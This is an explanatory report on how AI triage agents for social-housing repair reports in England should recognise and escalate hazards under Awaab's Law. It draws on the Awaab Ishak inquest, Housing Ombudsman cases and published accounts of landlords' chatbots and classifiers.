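# How AI triage agents should escalate possible safety hazards in tenant repair reports

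## How repair reports are sorted, and what the law counts as urgent

Repair triage means deciding how soon a landlord should respond to a fault a tenant has reported. Most reports concern something minor, such as a dripping tap or a cupboard door off its hinge. A few describe a danger to life or health in much the same words, and whoever takes the report has to recognise the danger. Call-centre staff have usually done this by telephone, but landlords increasingly use AI for the first conversation, which raises the question of when the software should stop treating a report as routine.

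In England the question matters most in social housing, where landlords must meet legal deadlines. The Housing Ombudsman's *Guidance on complaints involving hazards* describes social housing as homes let below market rent to people who cannot buy a home or rent privately. The landlords are local councils and other registered providers, mainly housing associations.

### From a tenant's message to a priority code

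Tenants don't have to report a fault in any particular way, according to *Hazards in social housing*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, though a landlord may ask them to use a dedicated phone number, email address or app. The Housing Ombudsman lists housing officers, contractors, carers, social workers and neighbours among the people who can also put a landlord on notice of a fault, and a formal complaint can count as a report too.

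A call handler taking a repair report by phone typically asks what has gone wrong, picks the nearest match from a list of faults and gives the job a priority code. Landlords write their own codes, but a common scheme uses an emergency code for jobs that need a visit within about a day, an urgent code for those that need one within about a week, and a routine code for repairs that can wait some weeks. The code depends mostly on the fault, so a total loss of heating ranks above a broken extractor fan regardless of who lives in the flat.

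Even this simple sorting gives uneven results. Housemark, which collects performance data from social landlords, reports that most landlords record between 20 and 100 emergency repairs per 1,000 homes, with a median of 65. Older and colder buildings must account for part of that spread, but some of it probably comes from different habits in choosing the code.

An AI triage agent is software that takes a tenant's repair report in conversation, by text or voice, and assigns or proposes its urgency. For example, a chat window might ask which room has mould, how far it has spread and who sleeps there, then propose a priority for staff to approve. Escalation means moving a report to a more urgent response, a human decision-maker or an emergency service. If a tenant reports a ceiling leak coming through a light fitting, the agent escalates by connecting the tenant to the emergency desk instead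 of arranging an ordinary plumbing appointment.

Under-escalation is giving a report a less urgent response than its facts require. For example, if a tenant writes that the boiler keeps cutting out and everyone at home has had headaches, an agent that books a heating engineer for next week has missed possible carbon monoxide poisoning. Over-escalation is giving a report a more urgent response than its facts require, such as sending a plumber at midnight to fix a tap that drips into a basin. Health researchers call these errors under-triage and over-triage. Under-escalation can harm the household, while over-escalation costs the landlord money and can delay repairs for other tenants who need the plumber.

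### Two categories of hazard and one test

Since October 2025, English social landlords have had statutory deadlines to meet as well as their own codes. *The Hazards in Social Housing (Prescribed Requirements) (England) Regulations 2025* (2025) set these deadlines. The regulations are known as Awaab's Law, after Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died in 2020 after prolonged exposure to mould in his social home. An amended and much wider version took effect on 30 November 2026.

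The Housing Ombudsman's *Awaab's Law and hazards support guide* describes a hazard as a potential risk of harm to a household from the condition of its home. Awaab's Law sets deadlines for two categories of hazard. A hazard is an emergency if a reasonable landlord would make it safe within 24 hours, and significant if a reasonable landlord would take longer than that but no more than 15 working days. Any other repair is out of scope and follows the landlord's ordinary timetable.

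The legal definition of urgency depends on how quickly a sensible landlord would act. *Awaab's Law* (2026), the hazard triage guidance from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), explains how to apply this test. The test is objective, and courts can hold landlords to it. Landlords should weigh the severity of the hazard, the tenants' age and health, and the scale of the works, but not their own budget or staffing. They can also make a home safe without fully repairing it, for example by providing temporary heaters while an engineer waits for a boiler part, or by closing off the area under a ceiling that may be unsafe.

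The 15-day figure is new. The regulations Parliament first approved defined a significant hazard as one that a reasonable landlord would deal with "as a matter of urgency". The change gives landlords a more definite test, but it also excludes some dangers that have no quick remedy. MHCLG gives the example of large panel systems, a method of building blocks of flats from prefabricated concrete panels. If only major structural work could make such a block safe, no reasonable landlord could finish in 15 working days, so the problem is out of scope and other legislation governs it. "Out of scope" therefore covers both a spot of mould on bathroom sealant and a defect that could threaten a whole building, and an AI triage agent would make a serious mistake if it treated the label as meaning "harmless".

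The law also covers a hazard only if it arises from a deficiency in the home, or in a building or land for which the landlord is responsible, and does not result mainly from the tenant's breach of the tenancy. Landlords have sometimes blamed mould on the way tenants live. The government's draft guidance for landlords, *Awaab's Law* (2025), called that assumption unacceptable because cooking, bathing and drying clothes all make moisture and are unlikely to breach a tenancy.

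### The deadlines, and when they start

MHCLG lists the landlord's duties in a collection of official documents, *Awaab’s Law in the social rented sector*. The table applies them to a hypothetical report that reaches a landlord at 10am on Monday 11 January 2027. For the significant hazard, it shows what happens if the investigator takes all the time allowed.

| Landlord's duty | Time allowed | Latest date in the example |
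|---|---|---|
| Investigate a potential emergency hazard and make it safe | 24 hours | 10am, Tuesday 12 January |
| Investigate a potential significant hazard | 10 working days | Monday 25 January |
| Give the tenant a written summary of the findings | 3 working days after the investigation | Thursday 28 January |
| Make a significant hazard safe | 5 working days after the investigation | Monday 1 February |
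| Start further works to stop the hazard coming back | 5 working days after the investigation, or 12 weeks if an earlier start is impracticable | Monday 1 February, or Monday 19 April |

If the landlord cannot make the home safe in time, it must offer the household suitable accommodation elsewhere and pay for it. It does not have to send the written summary if it has finished all the required work by the date the summary is due.

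The time limits run from when the landlord becomes aware of a potential hazard, even if nobody has confirmed it. For a significant hazard, the ten working days begin on the next working day. The limit for an emergency is counted in hours, so if notice comes in at 2am, the Housing Ombudsman expects the landlord to have finished investigating by 2am the following day.

Under *The Hazards in Social Housing (Prescribed Requirements) (England) Regulations 2025*, the 24 hours start when a landlord that knows of a problem has reasonable grounds to believe it is an emergency, which may be after the first report. If a tenant reports a leak on Monday and adds on Wednesday that the sockets are sparking, the 24 hours start on Wednesday. If the landlord finds an emergency hazard during an ordinary ten-day investigation, it has 24 hours from the end of that investigation to complete the safety work.

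It takes little for a landlord to count as aware of a hazard. In an example from the draft guidance, a tenant mentions damp to a maintenance officer who has called about something else, and the landlord is aware from that conversation, whether or not the officer passes it on. It is less clear whether a landlord is aware of a message that only software has read. If a tenant reports a material change, meaning new information such as worsening mould or a new symptom, the landlord must assess the hazard again, and the Housing Ombudsman treats the time limits as starting again.

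The regulations separate this first sorting from the later investigation, which a "competent investigator" must carry out. This is someone the landlord reasonably believes to have the necessary skills and experience. They can often work remotely from photographs or video, but must inspect in person if the tenant asks in time. The first sorting determines which deadline the landlord works to. In the January example, if a call handler or AI triage agent mistook an emergency for a significant hazard, the household could wait until 25 January for an investigation that was due on the 12th. If the report were wrongly marked out of scope, the legal deadline would still run, but nobody at the landlord would be working to it.

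### What each phase covers

The government brought the law in by stages. Phase 1 began on 27 October 2025 and covered all emergency hazards, of every type except overcrowding, together with significant hazards from damp and mould. Phase 2 extended the rules on significant hazards to seven more groups, which MHCLG's *Social tenants get stronger protections from unsafe homes* (2026) lists on the day they came into force:

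- excess cold
- excess heat
- falls, whether on a flat surface, on stairs or from one level to another
- collapse of all or part of the structure
- fires and explosions
- dangerous electrics
- poor hygiene, for example from pests or faulty sanitation

Phase 3 is due to add the remaining hazard types, again excluding overcrowding. MHCLG's *Safer social homes with stronger Awaab’s Law protections* (2026), an explainer for tenants, gives 2027 as the planned year.

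The law already covered some electrical and fire dangers before Phase 2. Live exposed wiring, for example, has carried the 24-hour deadline since October 2025. Phase 2 sets deadlines for less urgent hazards, such as an electrical fault that could hurt someone but can safely wait a few days. These are harder to triage than a gas leak, which is fairly obvious, because a cold flat or a loose stair rail may be a nuisance to one household and a serious risk to another. *Awaab's Law Phase 2* (2026), by the law firm Bevan Brittan, makes a similar point that many reports will not clearly name a hazard, so frontline staff will have to gather enough facts to recognise one.

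### How landlords have applied the test so far

Experience in the first year suggests that the test is hard to apply. In the first month of Housemark's data on the law, landlords' counts of emergency hazards ranged from zero to 160 per 1,000. Landlords with the highest counts said that contact-centre staff were starting the emergency process as a precaution, while those with the lowest counted an emergency only after a more formal investigation. By May 2026, after Housemark had worked through the guidance with its members and checked their data more strictly, the figures were much closer, so much of the original gap came from differences in definitions and record-keeping.

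Housemark's figures on speed look better. Landlords have resolved more than 95% of emergency hazards within 24 hours since the count began, and after eight months they were investigating 96% of significant damp and mould hazards within ten working days. Both percentages count only hazards that somebody had already recognised, so they would leave out a dangerous report that a call handler had coded as routine.

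For MHCLG's *Awaab's Law* (2026), a study of how Phase 1 was working, the research company Verian interviewed 30 tenants and 35 landlords between December 2025 and March 2026. Landlords did not always pick up at first contact that someone in the household was vulnerable, meaning that their age, illness, pregnancy or similar circumstances made a hazard more dangerous to them. When landlords did pick this up, the response tended to be faster and better organised. Landlords also described classing too many cases as emergencies because they feared breaking the law. Verian chose participants for their relevant experience, so the study cannot show how common either problem is. It does suggest that AI triage agents are joining a human service that both under-escalates and over-escalates reports.

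Many of the landlords wanted clearer benchmarks, and some had made their own, such as visual scales for grading mould. MHCLG's triage guidance, published in the same month as the study, offers prompt questions and example scenarios but sets no thresholds for temperature or the amount of mould, because the ministry wants landlords to judge each case on the circumstances of the people in it. An AI triage agent therefore has no official number to look up. A fixed threshold would make decisions more consistent and be far easier to program, but it would miss households for whom a smaller patch of mould is dangerous.

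### The household and the notional occupant

Council officers in England have used the Housing Health and Safety Rating System (HHSRS) since 2006 to assess hazards in homes of every tenure. An assessor estimates how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then combines the two into a score. The government simplified the system for inspections starting on or after 23 June 2026. *The Housing Health and Safety Rating System (England) Amendment Regulations 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ashfords, lists the new bands. A score of 1,000 or more is "high" and makes the hazard category 1. Scores from 100 to 999 are "medium" and lower scores are "low", and both are category 2.

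Councils must act on category 1 hazards and may choose whether to act on category 2 hazards. An estimated 4% of social rented homes had category 1 hazards in 2022, compared with 12% of privately rented homes, according to MHCLG's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Housing Health and Safety Rating System (HHSRS) Operating* (2026). The revision it explains merged the 29 hazard types into 21. Awaab's Law takes its hazard types from the HHSRS but does not require an HHSRS assessment or a category 1 score.

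The HHSRS score assumes a notional vulnerable occupant, an imagined person of the kind the hazard threatens most. This suits an inspection regime because the score describes the building and stays valid when tenants change. Under Awaab's Law, the landlord must consider the people who actually live there. The draft guidance gave the example of a damp home that scores only category 2 but poses a significant risk to a particular tenant because of age or ill health. Conversely, a steep staircase might score badly because the assessment assumes a frail older occupant, while the repair is less pressing for the two fit adults who live there. MHCLG still warns landlords against looking only for vulnerable tenants, since some hazards can endanger anyone.

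A fault code therefore cannot settle the legal category without information about the household, and the conversation with the tenant is only one source of that information. The regulations refer to a reasonable landlord with the "relevant knowledge", meaning whatever the actual landlord knows, or reasonably ought to know, about the occupier's health and circumstances. When the Housing Ombudsman examines a case, this includes information the landlord has held since the start of the tenancy. If the tenancy file records a child's asthma and the tenant does not mention it when reporting mould, the landlord may still be held responsible for failing to consider it. An AI triage agent without access to the file would have less information than the landlord is legally expected to have.

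### Who checks the landlord's decision

The landlord makes the first assessment of urgency. A tenant who disagrees can complain to the landlord and then take the complaint to the Housing Ombudsman, who can order the landlord to act or pay compensation. The Ombudsman looks at what the landlord knew or ought to have known, whether it applied the right criteria, and whether its assessment was obviously wrong, and expects documents to show this. It does not decide for itself whether a risk was imminent, but it can find that a landlord put a report in the wrong category.

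Tenants can also go to court, because the duties form part of the tenancy agreement. A landlord has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to comply. Housing association tenants can ask the council for an HHSRS inspection, but council tenants don't have this option because a council cannot take enforcement action against itself. The Regulator of Social Housing regulates each landlord as a whole organisation. Under its Safety and Quality Standard, landlords must keep homes free of serious hazards and have up-to-date knowledge of their condition.

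Scotland and Wales have introduced provisions similar to Awaab's Law that focus mainly on damp and mould, according to Housemark. Private landlords in England have duties to repair and to keep homes fit to live in, and councils can enforce the HHSRS against them. Awaab's Law did not apply to these landlords at the end of November 2026, when the government was still consulting on the extension it had proposed on 9 October in MHCLG's *Extending Awaab's Law to private rented tenancies and to licences* (2026).

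## The Awaab Ishak case and other reports that were treated as routine

Awaab Ishak died in hospital on 21 December 2020, eight days after his second birthday. He had lived all his life in a one-bedroom flat in Rochdale owned by Rochdale Boroughwide Housing (RBH), a not-for-profit landlord with about 12,500 homes. Joanne Kearsley, the senior coroner for Manchester North, concluded on 15 November 2022 that prolonged exposure to mould in the flat had caused the respiratory condition that led to his death. RBH had several chances to recognise the danger, some through ordinary reports of mould and others through channels that the repairs staff never saw.

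### What the family and health workers reported

Kearsley, in *Inquest Touching the Death of Awaab Ishak*, dated the main warnings and RBH's responses as follows.

| Date | Who raised the mould, and how | What RBH did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Awaab's father, Faisal Abdullah, reported it to RBH | Told him to paint over it |
| June 2020 | Abdullah instructed solicitors, who began a disrepair claim | Inspected on 14 July and confirmed the mould, but held back treatment because of the claim |
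| 9 July 2020 | A health visitor who had seen the mould wrote to RBH about the possible effect on Awaab's health | Did not treat the mould |
| November 2020 | The health visitor sent her letter again at Abdullah's request | Did not treat the mould |
| 20 November 2020 | Awaab's mother, Aisha Amin, showed an RBH inspector round the flat when he came about a possible leak into the flat below | The inspector recommended mould treatment and a ventilation survey, but RBH had not treated the mould when Awaab died |

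The advice in 2017 was incomplete because nobody made clear to Abdullah, who had recently arrived from Sudan, that he needed specialist paint. Kearsley thought he had probably repainted more than once over the next two years as the mould came back. She found no evidence that anyone told RBH about this before June 2020, although BBC News' *Awaab Ishak*, published after the inquest, describes repeated reports.

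Poor records may explain some of that disagreement. The Housing Ombudsman's *Special Report on Rochdale Boroughwide Housing* (2023) found no record of the family's report of a broken bathroom fan, but it did find that staff had logged another repair for the family's flat, number 196, under number 186. A missing entry in RBH's files is therefore weak evidence that the family did not report a problem.

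The inspection on 14 July was meant only to check the solicitors' claims about the kitchen and bathroom. The disrepair manager found mould on the walls and ceilings of both rooms and in a bedroom cupboard. He saw no sign of damp or a leak, and a plumber later checked this. He noted that the mould needed treatment, but nothing more was done about it.

In November the inspector again visited about something other than the mould. Amin spoke very little English and the inspector had no interpreter, so she could not explain how far the mould had spread or how it was affecting the family. She was visibly pregnant and distressed. RBH had a scheme called Eyes Wide Open that let staff refer households they were worried about, but according to the Housing Ombudsman, the inspector did not use it because he considered the mould "a standard repair". An internal email after the visit described the mould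 as severe and listed the work needed, including fans for the bathroom and kitchen.

### Where the health visitor's warning stopped

The health visitor, a professional who supports families with young children, first saw the mould on 1 July 2020, when Abdullah asked for help with the family's application to move. Her letter to RBH was dated five days before the July inspection, though it may have arrived later. She wrote that a small child lived in the flat and that the mould might be harming him, which should have changed the priority.

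RBH kept its customer records in one database and its rehousing applications in another. The customer database, which held the tenancy details and service requests, listed Abdullah as the only occupant. The rehousing database held details of Amin, her pregnancy and Awaab. The Housing Ombudsman found that the health warning came in through the rehousing channel and never reached the repairs department. (The special report attributes the warning to a midwife, but Kearsley's findings, which rest on the health visitor's own evidence, identify her as the sender.)

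The staff who handled the mould reports all said they would have done more had they known about a child. Nearly Legal's *An Avoidable Death* (2022), a housing lawyer's commentary on the inquest, includes the disrepair manager among those who did not know. This seems a weak excuse, since he was in the family's home and could have asked who lived there. The Ombudsman thought any assessment of the risk should have included that question.

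Health services also failed to pass on information reliably. The health visitor did not copy her letter to Awaab's GP, who knew about his frequent visits for coughs and infections but did not learn of the mould until 16 December. In September a community midwife filled in a form for children's services about the mould and Awaab's health, but Kearsley found no evidence that it arrived. She also found that on the day Awaab died, a nursing team should have told his parents to call an ambulance or take him directly to Royal Oldham Hospital. His parents took him to an urgent care centre instead. This failure of medical triage contributed to his death, though Kearsley attributed the underlying respiratory condition entirely to the mould.

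### The "lifestyle" explanation

RBH's call handlers worked from a flowchart. In 2020, they were supposed to ask a tenant with mould whether there was a leak and, if there wasn't, go straight to asking whether the tenant was drying clothes indoors, failing to heat or ventilate the home, or not using the extractor fan. The questions that the Housing Ombudsman lists from this script are all about the cause of the mould, and none are about who was exposed to it.

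Staff reached the same explanation when they visited, deciding that the family practised "ritual bathing" with a bucket. They never asked the family about this, and Abdullah denied it. The Ombudsman traced the idea to a bucket staff had seen, water damage to the bath panel, and one employee's experience of other tenants of similar ethnicity. After Awaab's death, a professional assessment found that defective plumbing had made the toilet leak, which damaged the panel. RBH accepted at the inquest that blaming bathing habits had been "inappropriate", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Coroner to issue report to government after two year old boy dies*.

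Kearsley (2022), in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, attributed the moisture to ordinary cooking, washing and drying of clothes in a flat too poorly ventilated to clear it. The bathroom had no window and a fan that barely worked. The kitchen had no mechanical ventilation, and its window opened onto a shared walkway. She did not find that leaks had caused the mould, so the two accounts differ about the plumbing, but neither supports the idea that the family lived in an unusual way.

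The lifestyle explanation was particularly damaging to triage because it led staff to assign blame before anyone had considered how dangerous the mould was. Mould can harm a two-year-old's lungs wherever the moisture comes from. But once staff had attributed it to cooking and bathing, the natural response was to give the tenant advice, which has no deadline.

RBH's rule for setting priorities would not have corrected the mistake. It graded mould by the number of rooms affected. Up to two rooms was low priority, up to three was medium, and the time allowed for treatment ranged from 10 to 90 days. The health visitor was shown mould in two rooms, which would have made the job low priority even though the flat had only four. By the Ombudsman's count, three of the four rooms and the hallway had mould when Awaab died, so the job might still have been graded no higher than medium. Kearsley, however,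 found significant mould in every room. The rule took no account of how severe the mould was or whether a child slept in the room.

### How the legal claim stopped repairs

When a tenant brought a disrepair claim, RBH would wait for the tenant's solicitors to agree the repairs before doing them. Kearsley heard that other housing associations did the same, and she raised the practice with ministers as a risk to other lives. Nearly Legal points out that the official procedure for such claims does not require landlords to wait, and that they have good reason to hurry because compensation grows with delay.

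RBH sent the results of its July inspection to the solicitors and heard nothing. The solicitors closed their file in September without telling RBH, because their policy was not to inform landlords when they dropped a case. In November, after the second inspection, RBH staff checked for a reply, found none and did not chase one. The sender of the email that described the mould as severe also acknowledged that, because of the claim, nobody would raise the repairs as jobs. RBH did not need the solicitors' permission to do the repairs, but it waited for it for about three months after they had stopped acting for the family.

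Better triage of the first message would not have been enough here, because the claim still blocked the work after a member of staff had seen the mould and recommended the right repairs by November. An AI triage agent could face the same problem if the landlord's software sends every message from a tenant with an open claim to the legal team. Hazard reports need to go to the repairs desk separately, whatever happens to the claim.

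### Four later cases

The Housing Ombudsman's published decisions contain many more reports that landlords misjudged, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. They cover only complaints that tenants pursued past the landlord, and the thematic reports select the findings of severe maladministration, the most serious verdict. These normally make up about 2% of findings, according to Local Government Lawyer. Property118's *Social housing landlords fail to tackle repairs ahead of Awaab’s law* (2025) puts the share of complaints upheld in 2024–25 at 71%, but that figure excludes the far larger number of repairs that go well. Complaints data also leaves out tenants who never complain. A telephone review that RBH commissioned in 2021 missed the mould on Awaab's estate, and a survey in late 2022 found damp and mould in 80% of homes there.

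The cases can show how a dangerous report comes to look routine. A tenant of the housing association L&Q reported water coming through the bathroom light and switched the light off at the supply for safety. This was a fairly obvious electrical danger, but L&Q did not treat the leak as an emergency. It told the tenant it had solved the problem, and the tenant replied the same day that the leak was continuing. Two months later the ceiling collapsed. The tenant said that the leak had also cut the power and stopped the electric shower.

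L&Q sent an electrician that day. The notes suggest that the electrician made the light safe but did not check the shower, and L&Q marked the job complete while water was still coming in. It also marked a later appointment complete although nobody had turned up. The leak stopped almost seven months after the first report. By then, the household included people reportedly injured by falling debris and a tenant who was struggling to breathe. *Learning from Severe Maladministration*, the Housing Ombudsman's May 2025 report on emergency repairs, records that L&Q offered £120 in compensation and the Ombudsman ordered £3,000.

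Hackney council rightly treated a loss of heating as an emergency, but wrongly downgraded it after the first visit failed to fix it. A council tenant with asthma reported on 13 February 2024 that she had no heating or hot water. The council raised an emergency order, and an operative visited on 14 February, noted that the boiler needed connecting to the power, and left it unrepaired. The next day the council raised a new order at "normal priority", which allowed 20 working days. The tenant still had no heating at all, yet the council's own policy allowed only seven working days for a partial loss.

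Workers returned on 11 March but left without fixing the boiler because they felt uncomfortable with the tenant's behaviour. In April she reported damp and mould, and the council accepted that the lack of heating could have contributed. The boiler did not work again until 24 July. The council said she had repeatedly failed to give access, which she denied. The Housing Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (202343128)* (2025) found severe maladministration, although the Ombudsman treated the access problems as mitigating when setting compensation. The decision does not explain the change of priority. Most likely, whoever raised the second order coded it by the work left to do, a boiler repair, and did not carry over the emergency that had prompted it.

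A Hull City Council tenant reported dangerously hot water among other complaints. On 6 March 2025 she told the council that her hot water was too hot. On 5 April she said that it was scalding her hands, that her wet room was mouldy, that leaks from it had damaged the kitchen and tripped the electrics, and that she wanted a bath installed. Her formal complaint ten days later covered a blocked drain, a leaking toilet and the wet room, and mentioned the scalding water again. She reported the hot water for a fourth time in June.

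The council's replies discussed at length whether it should pay for a bath, but neither of its complaint responses mentioned the hot water. The Housing Ombudsman's *Kingston upon Hull City Council (202515680)* (2026) records no evidence that anyone followed it up or checked the electrics in April. The council therefore never assigned the scalding water a priority at all. The Ombudsman found maladministration and ordered an inspection of the hot water, more than a year after the tenant first reported it. The wider dispute was less one-sided, since she had refused some of the repairs the council offered.

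A tenant in Lambeth reported that a "strange sticky substance was oozing" from a shared pipe behind her bathroom wall. It was sewage, but she had no reason to know that and didn't use the word. Two months later she had to report it again, and the council opened up the wall, confirmed the source and taped a plastic bag over the hole. Eighteen months after her first report, the toilet would no longer flush. The council took three years to move her to temporary accommodation, according to the Housing Ombudsman's *Learning from Severe Maladministration* (2026), a March report on hazards. A system that searches for words such as "sewage" would have missed her first message, but asking where the substance was coming from and what it smelled like would probably have been enough to identify the hazard.

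### Recurring errors, and whether an AI agent would repeat them

Five errors recur across these cases. Landlords ignore facts about the household, read repeat reports one at a time, handle linked defects separately, assume the tenant caused the problem, and close a job after a partial fix. An AI triage agent might avoid some of these errors, depending mostly on the records and instructions the landlord gives it.

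The most obvious omission is information about the household. In Leicester, a home with a young baby went almost a year without heating, and the council never checked whether the family had a temporary heater. A December report on repairs includes a case in which a ceiling fell onto a sleeping child's bed. Announcing the report, the Housing Ombudsman (2025) said outcomes could have been different if landlords had adequately considered individual circumstances. Under some landlords' policies, according to the May 2025 report on emergencies, the priority of a summer heating failure may depend on a resident's age but not on their health.

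An AI agent can ask who lives in the home every time, even when the phones are busy. If it works well in the tenant's language, it could also have let Amin describe what RBH's inspector could not understand. But if RBH had connected the agent to its customer database, the agent would have found a record of one adult man living alone. That record would have been worse than none, because the agent might have skipped the question. A landlord's record should prompt the agent to check who lives in the home now, particularly when the record is old.

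Software has the clearest advantage over staff when tenants report a problem repeatedly. The March 2026 report includes the case of an elderly woman who reported sewage leaks 20 times over nine years. Perhaps no single call handler realised how often she had reported them, but an agent could read the whole history before its first reply and count the repeats as evidence that earlier repairs had failed. Staff do not always interpret repeat reports that way. When a father of three in another RBH flat reported mould after previous repairs, the landlord noted that he had mould "yet again" and suspected him of wanting a bigger home.

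An agent can use a flat's repair history only if the records exist and are filed under the right address. RBH had logged a repair against the wrong address, and it lost most of its old emails when it changed computer systems in late 2020. An agent that automatically merges new messages with open jobs could also lose information, for example by discarding as a duplicate the only message in which the tenant says that the sockets have started sparking.

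Linked defects get separated partly because repair systems take one fault per job. In Brent, a ceiling collapsed in the home of a family with five children. The council had outstanding roof repairs on record but did not tell the contractor, and then sent the wrong trade, who could not make the ceiling safe. The Housing Ombudsman's *Learning from severe maladministration report* (2026), which concerns windows, describes the same problem of repairs being treated in isolation when a bad window is also causing damp or cold. A language model should be able to identify the scalding water, the tripped electrics and the drain in the Hull tenant's messages. But if the booking system accepts only one fault code, the agent has to choose, and it may log the tenant's main demand instead of the most dangerous defect.

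The assumption that the tenant caused the problem is probably the easiest error for an AI agent to inherit. If RBH had automated its 2020 flowchart, the software would have asked about drying clothes more consistently than any call handler. Automation would also have removed the chance for a person to hear a toddler cough and doubt the assumption. An agent can pick up the same assumption from old case notes, and a model trained on past priority codes would learn from the judgements behind those codes.

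Similar comments have been reported outside Rochdale since the inquest. A tenant of Prima Housing Group, who had asthma, as did both her children, said that a member of staff had told council environmental health officers she was complaining because she wanted a larger home. Those officers had warned Prima in September 2023 about high moisture readings, blocked vents and the children's health. The Housing Ombudsman's *Prima Housing Group Limited (202510220)* (2026) finds no evidence that Prima acted on the warning until February 2024, though the remark about the tenant's motives is her allegation rather than a finding.

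Landlords can overlook a hazard by focusing on who is responsible for the work, even when nobody is blaming the tenant. The landlord ForHousing told a mother worried about lead paint that decoration was her responsibility and, without inspecting, said there was no risk. Her home test came back positive, and it took nine months to deal with her exposure. An agent with a rule that tenants handle their own decorating could give the same answer. It would need to check for a hazard before applying any rule about who pays for the work.

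Closing a job after a partial fix affects how the tenant's next report is read. At L&Q the record showed a completed job while the ceiling was still leaking, and at Hackney an emergency became an ordinary boiler repair once someone had attended. An AI agent that relied on the word "complete" would treat the tenant's next message as a new and perhaps minor fault. To avoid this, it could ask whether the original danger has gone and, if the tenant says it hasn't, restore the earlier priority until someone has checked.

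## AI systems that now take repair reports

Landlords and their suppliers use "AI" to describe quite different systems. Menus and keyword rules match the tenant's answers to a list. A text classifier labels incoming messages for staff to review, and a language-model agent holds the whole conversation and can book the repair. Many products combine these designs, which tend to miss hazards for different reasons.

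### Menus and keyword rules

In a menu system, the tenant picks a room and a fault from a list, or types a few words that the software compares with stored terms. The landlord has already given each fault a priority, so the tenant's choice sets the priority of the repair. The system then gives a fault code and either an appointment or a number to ring.

The tenant may have to make the hardest decision, whether the repair is an emergency, before reaching the list. Islington Council's *Before you report a repair* directs tenants to a different service for emergencies and gives them a link to check whether their repair is one. That should work for someone who smells gas. But a tenant with a headache and a boiler that keeps cutting out may think the boiler only needs an engineer and carry on to the routine form.

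Keyword rules fail when tenants describe what they see instead of naming the hazard. Wordnerds' *How do you prepare for Awaab's Law?* (2025), a webinar by a company that sells text-analysis software, gives the example of a tenant with damp who reports that "the paint's bubbling on my wall". Another might report excess cold by saying they can see their breath indoors. A search for "mould" or "cold" would miss both reports. However, a landlord can read every rule in a keyword system and see which one failed.

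### Classifiers that scan messages

Staff train a text classifier with examples. For excess cold, they might include "my house is freezing" and exclude "my freezer is broken", then correct the classifier's mistakes on real messages. It can then label emails, survey answers, complaints and call transcripts, and send an alert when it finds a likely hazard. The label usually names only the type of hazard, so a further rule or whoever reads the alert determines the urgency.

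The Guinness Partnership, a housing association, trained a separate model for each type of hazard, according to Wordnerds. It was also adding a survey question about whether tenants were confident that damp or mould would not come back, and a doubtful answer would reopen the case. This could catch some jobs that landlords close after a partial fix.

A classifier sorts messages without sending follow-up questions, so it may correctly label "my bathroom is black" as mould while the landlord never learns that a baby sleeps next door. It will probably also do worse on rare dangers, because a landlord has thousands of messages about damp to train it on and very few about carbon monoxide. In its demonstration, Wordnerds tagged 933 comments about damp and mould, but the company had invented the data and gives no figure for the hazards its models miss. Onward Homes, another housing association, built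 its own model to grade the severity of damp and mould. The HOMES UK conference programme describes the project but gives no results.

### Agents that converse and book work

Islington Council's agent, Matti, takes repair reports by WhatsApp and telephone. The council's *AI Assistant privacy notice*, updated in September 2026, describes the process. The tenant explains the problem and can send photographs. Matti identifies the property, retrieves housing and repair records if needed, and asks further questions. It then helps to categorise the repair and either arranges an appointment or creates a record for staff to act on.

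In this design, a language model judges urgency from the conversation, usually guided by the landlord's policy. *The Complete Guide to AI in Social Housing*, from Unify, a company that sells such agents, describes software that checks each report against the landlord's table of priorities, finds a contractor and confirms a time with the tenant within minutes. That speed is useful when the category is right, but if the model wrongly classes a hazard as routine, the tenant has a confirmed appointment three weeks away and no obvious reason to ring again.

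These agents typically miss hazards by accepting the tenant's description of the job. An agent can book a boiler engineer with only the address, the fault and a convenient morning, so the task doesn't require it to ask whether anyone feels ill.

Islington's notice suggests how this could happen. The council does not expect to handle health information through Matti, except in cases such as requests for disability adaptations. But a child's asthma can change the legal category of a patch of mould. The notice also rules out decisions by Matti that have legal or similarly significant effects, with examples such as decisions on council tax discounts. A repair category can be just as significant, because it may determine whether a household waits a day or several weeks. The notice does not explain whether staff check each category before Matti makes a booking.

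The council has reduced the risk by limiting the trial. In December 2025, Islington Council's *Report a repair on WhatsApp* offered the service to tenants on three estates. Its *Reporting repairs using WhatsApp or the automated phoneline* later opened the service to all the council's housing tenants, but only for non-emergency repairs inside the home. But a tenant who doesn't realise that a fault is dangerous will still report it to Matti, so the agent has to recognise emergencies, even if only to redirect them.

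*AI phone system handles tenant repairs for housing providers* (Loc, 2026) describes an AI phone line for out-of-hours emergencies that Ring Verity launched in November 2026. The system tells callers who smell gas or hear a carbon monoxide alarm to ring the gas emergency line. It logs leaks, heating failures and broken door locks as emergencies, checks for vulnerable people in the household, and books someone on call. It leaves dripping taps until working hours.

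These rules are sensible, but they could still miss carbon monoxide. If a caller had a failing boiler, a headache and no alarm, the agent would apparently treat the call as a heating problem. An operative might come that night, but the caller might not be told to leave the flat and ring the gas emergency line.

### What landlords and suppliers have published

In 2023, Derby City Council launched two assistants, Darcie for general enquiries and Ali for Derby Homes, which manages the council's housing. They had handled more than 3.2 million enquiries by their third anniversary, according to Derby City Council's *Council's digital helpers mark three years of success* (2026). Darcie handled 54% of its cases without staff, and Ali handled 44%. Darcie received a generative AI upgrade in May 2025, but Ali's was still pending a year later.

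Roberts reported in the BBC article *Council's AI helpers only resolve half of cases* that the overall share had barely changed in three years. A low share is not necessarily bad, because passing a dangerous report to a person is often the right thing to do, and training an agent to raise the share might discourage it from escalating. The 44% also covers every kind of housing enquiry and does not measure how many tenants got the right answer.

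Derby News' *Council's Darcie/Ali digital talker deflects 42% of callers with questionable answers* (2024) criticised a conversation about child abuse in which the assistant gave a safeguarding link for vulnerable adults. When the user marked the answer as unhelpful, the assistant explained how the repairs team logs reports. A caller who gave up at that point would presumably have counted towards the 42% of callers deflected, without having reached staff or received help. This was before Darcie's upgrade, so the current version may well do better.

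Government Technology's *Leading the AI revolution in local government* gives a more favourable account. Over the 50,000 calls after the upgrade, waiting times halved and 85% fewer calls went to the wrong place. The article also credits Darcie with detecting "emotional cues like vulnerability and frustration". Treating vulnerability as an emotional cue is risky for repairs, because a caller can sound calm while describing the damp room where a newborn sleeps.

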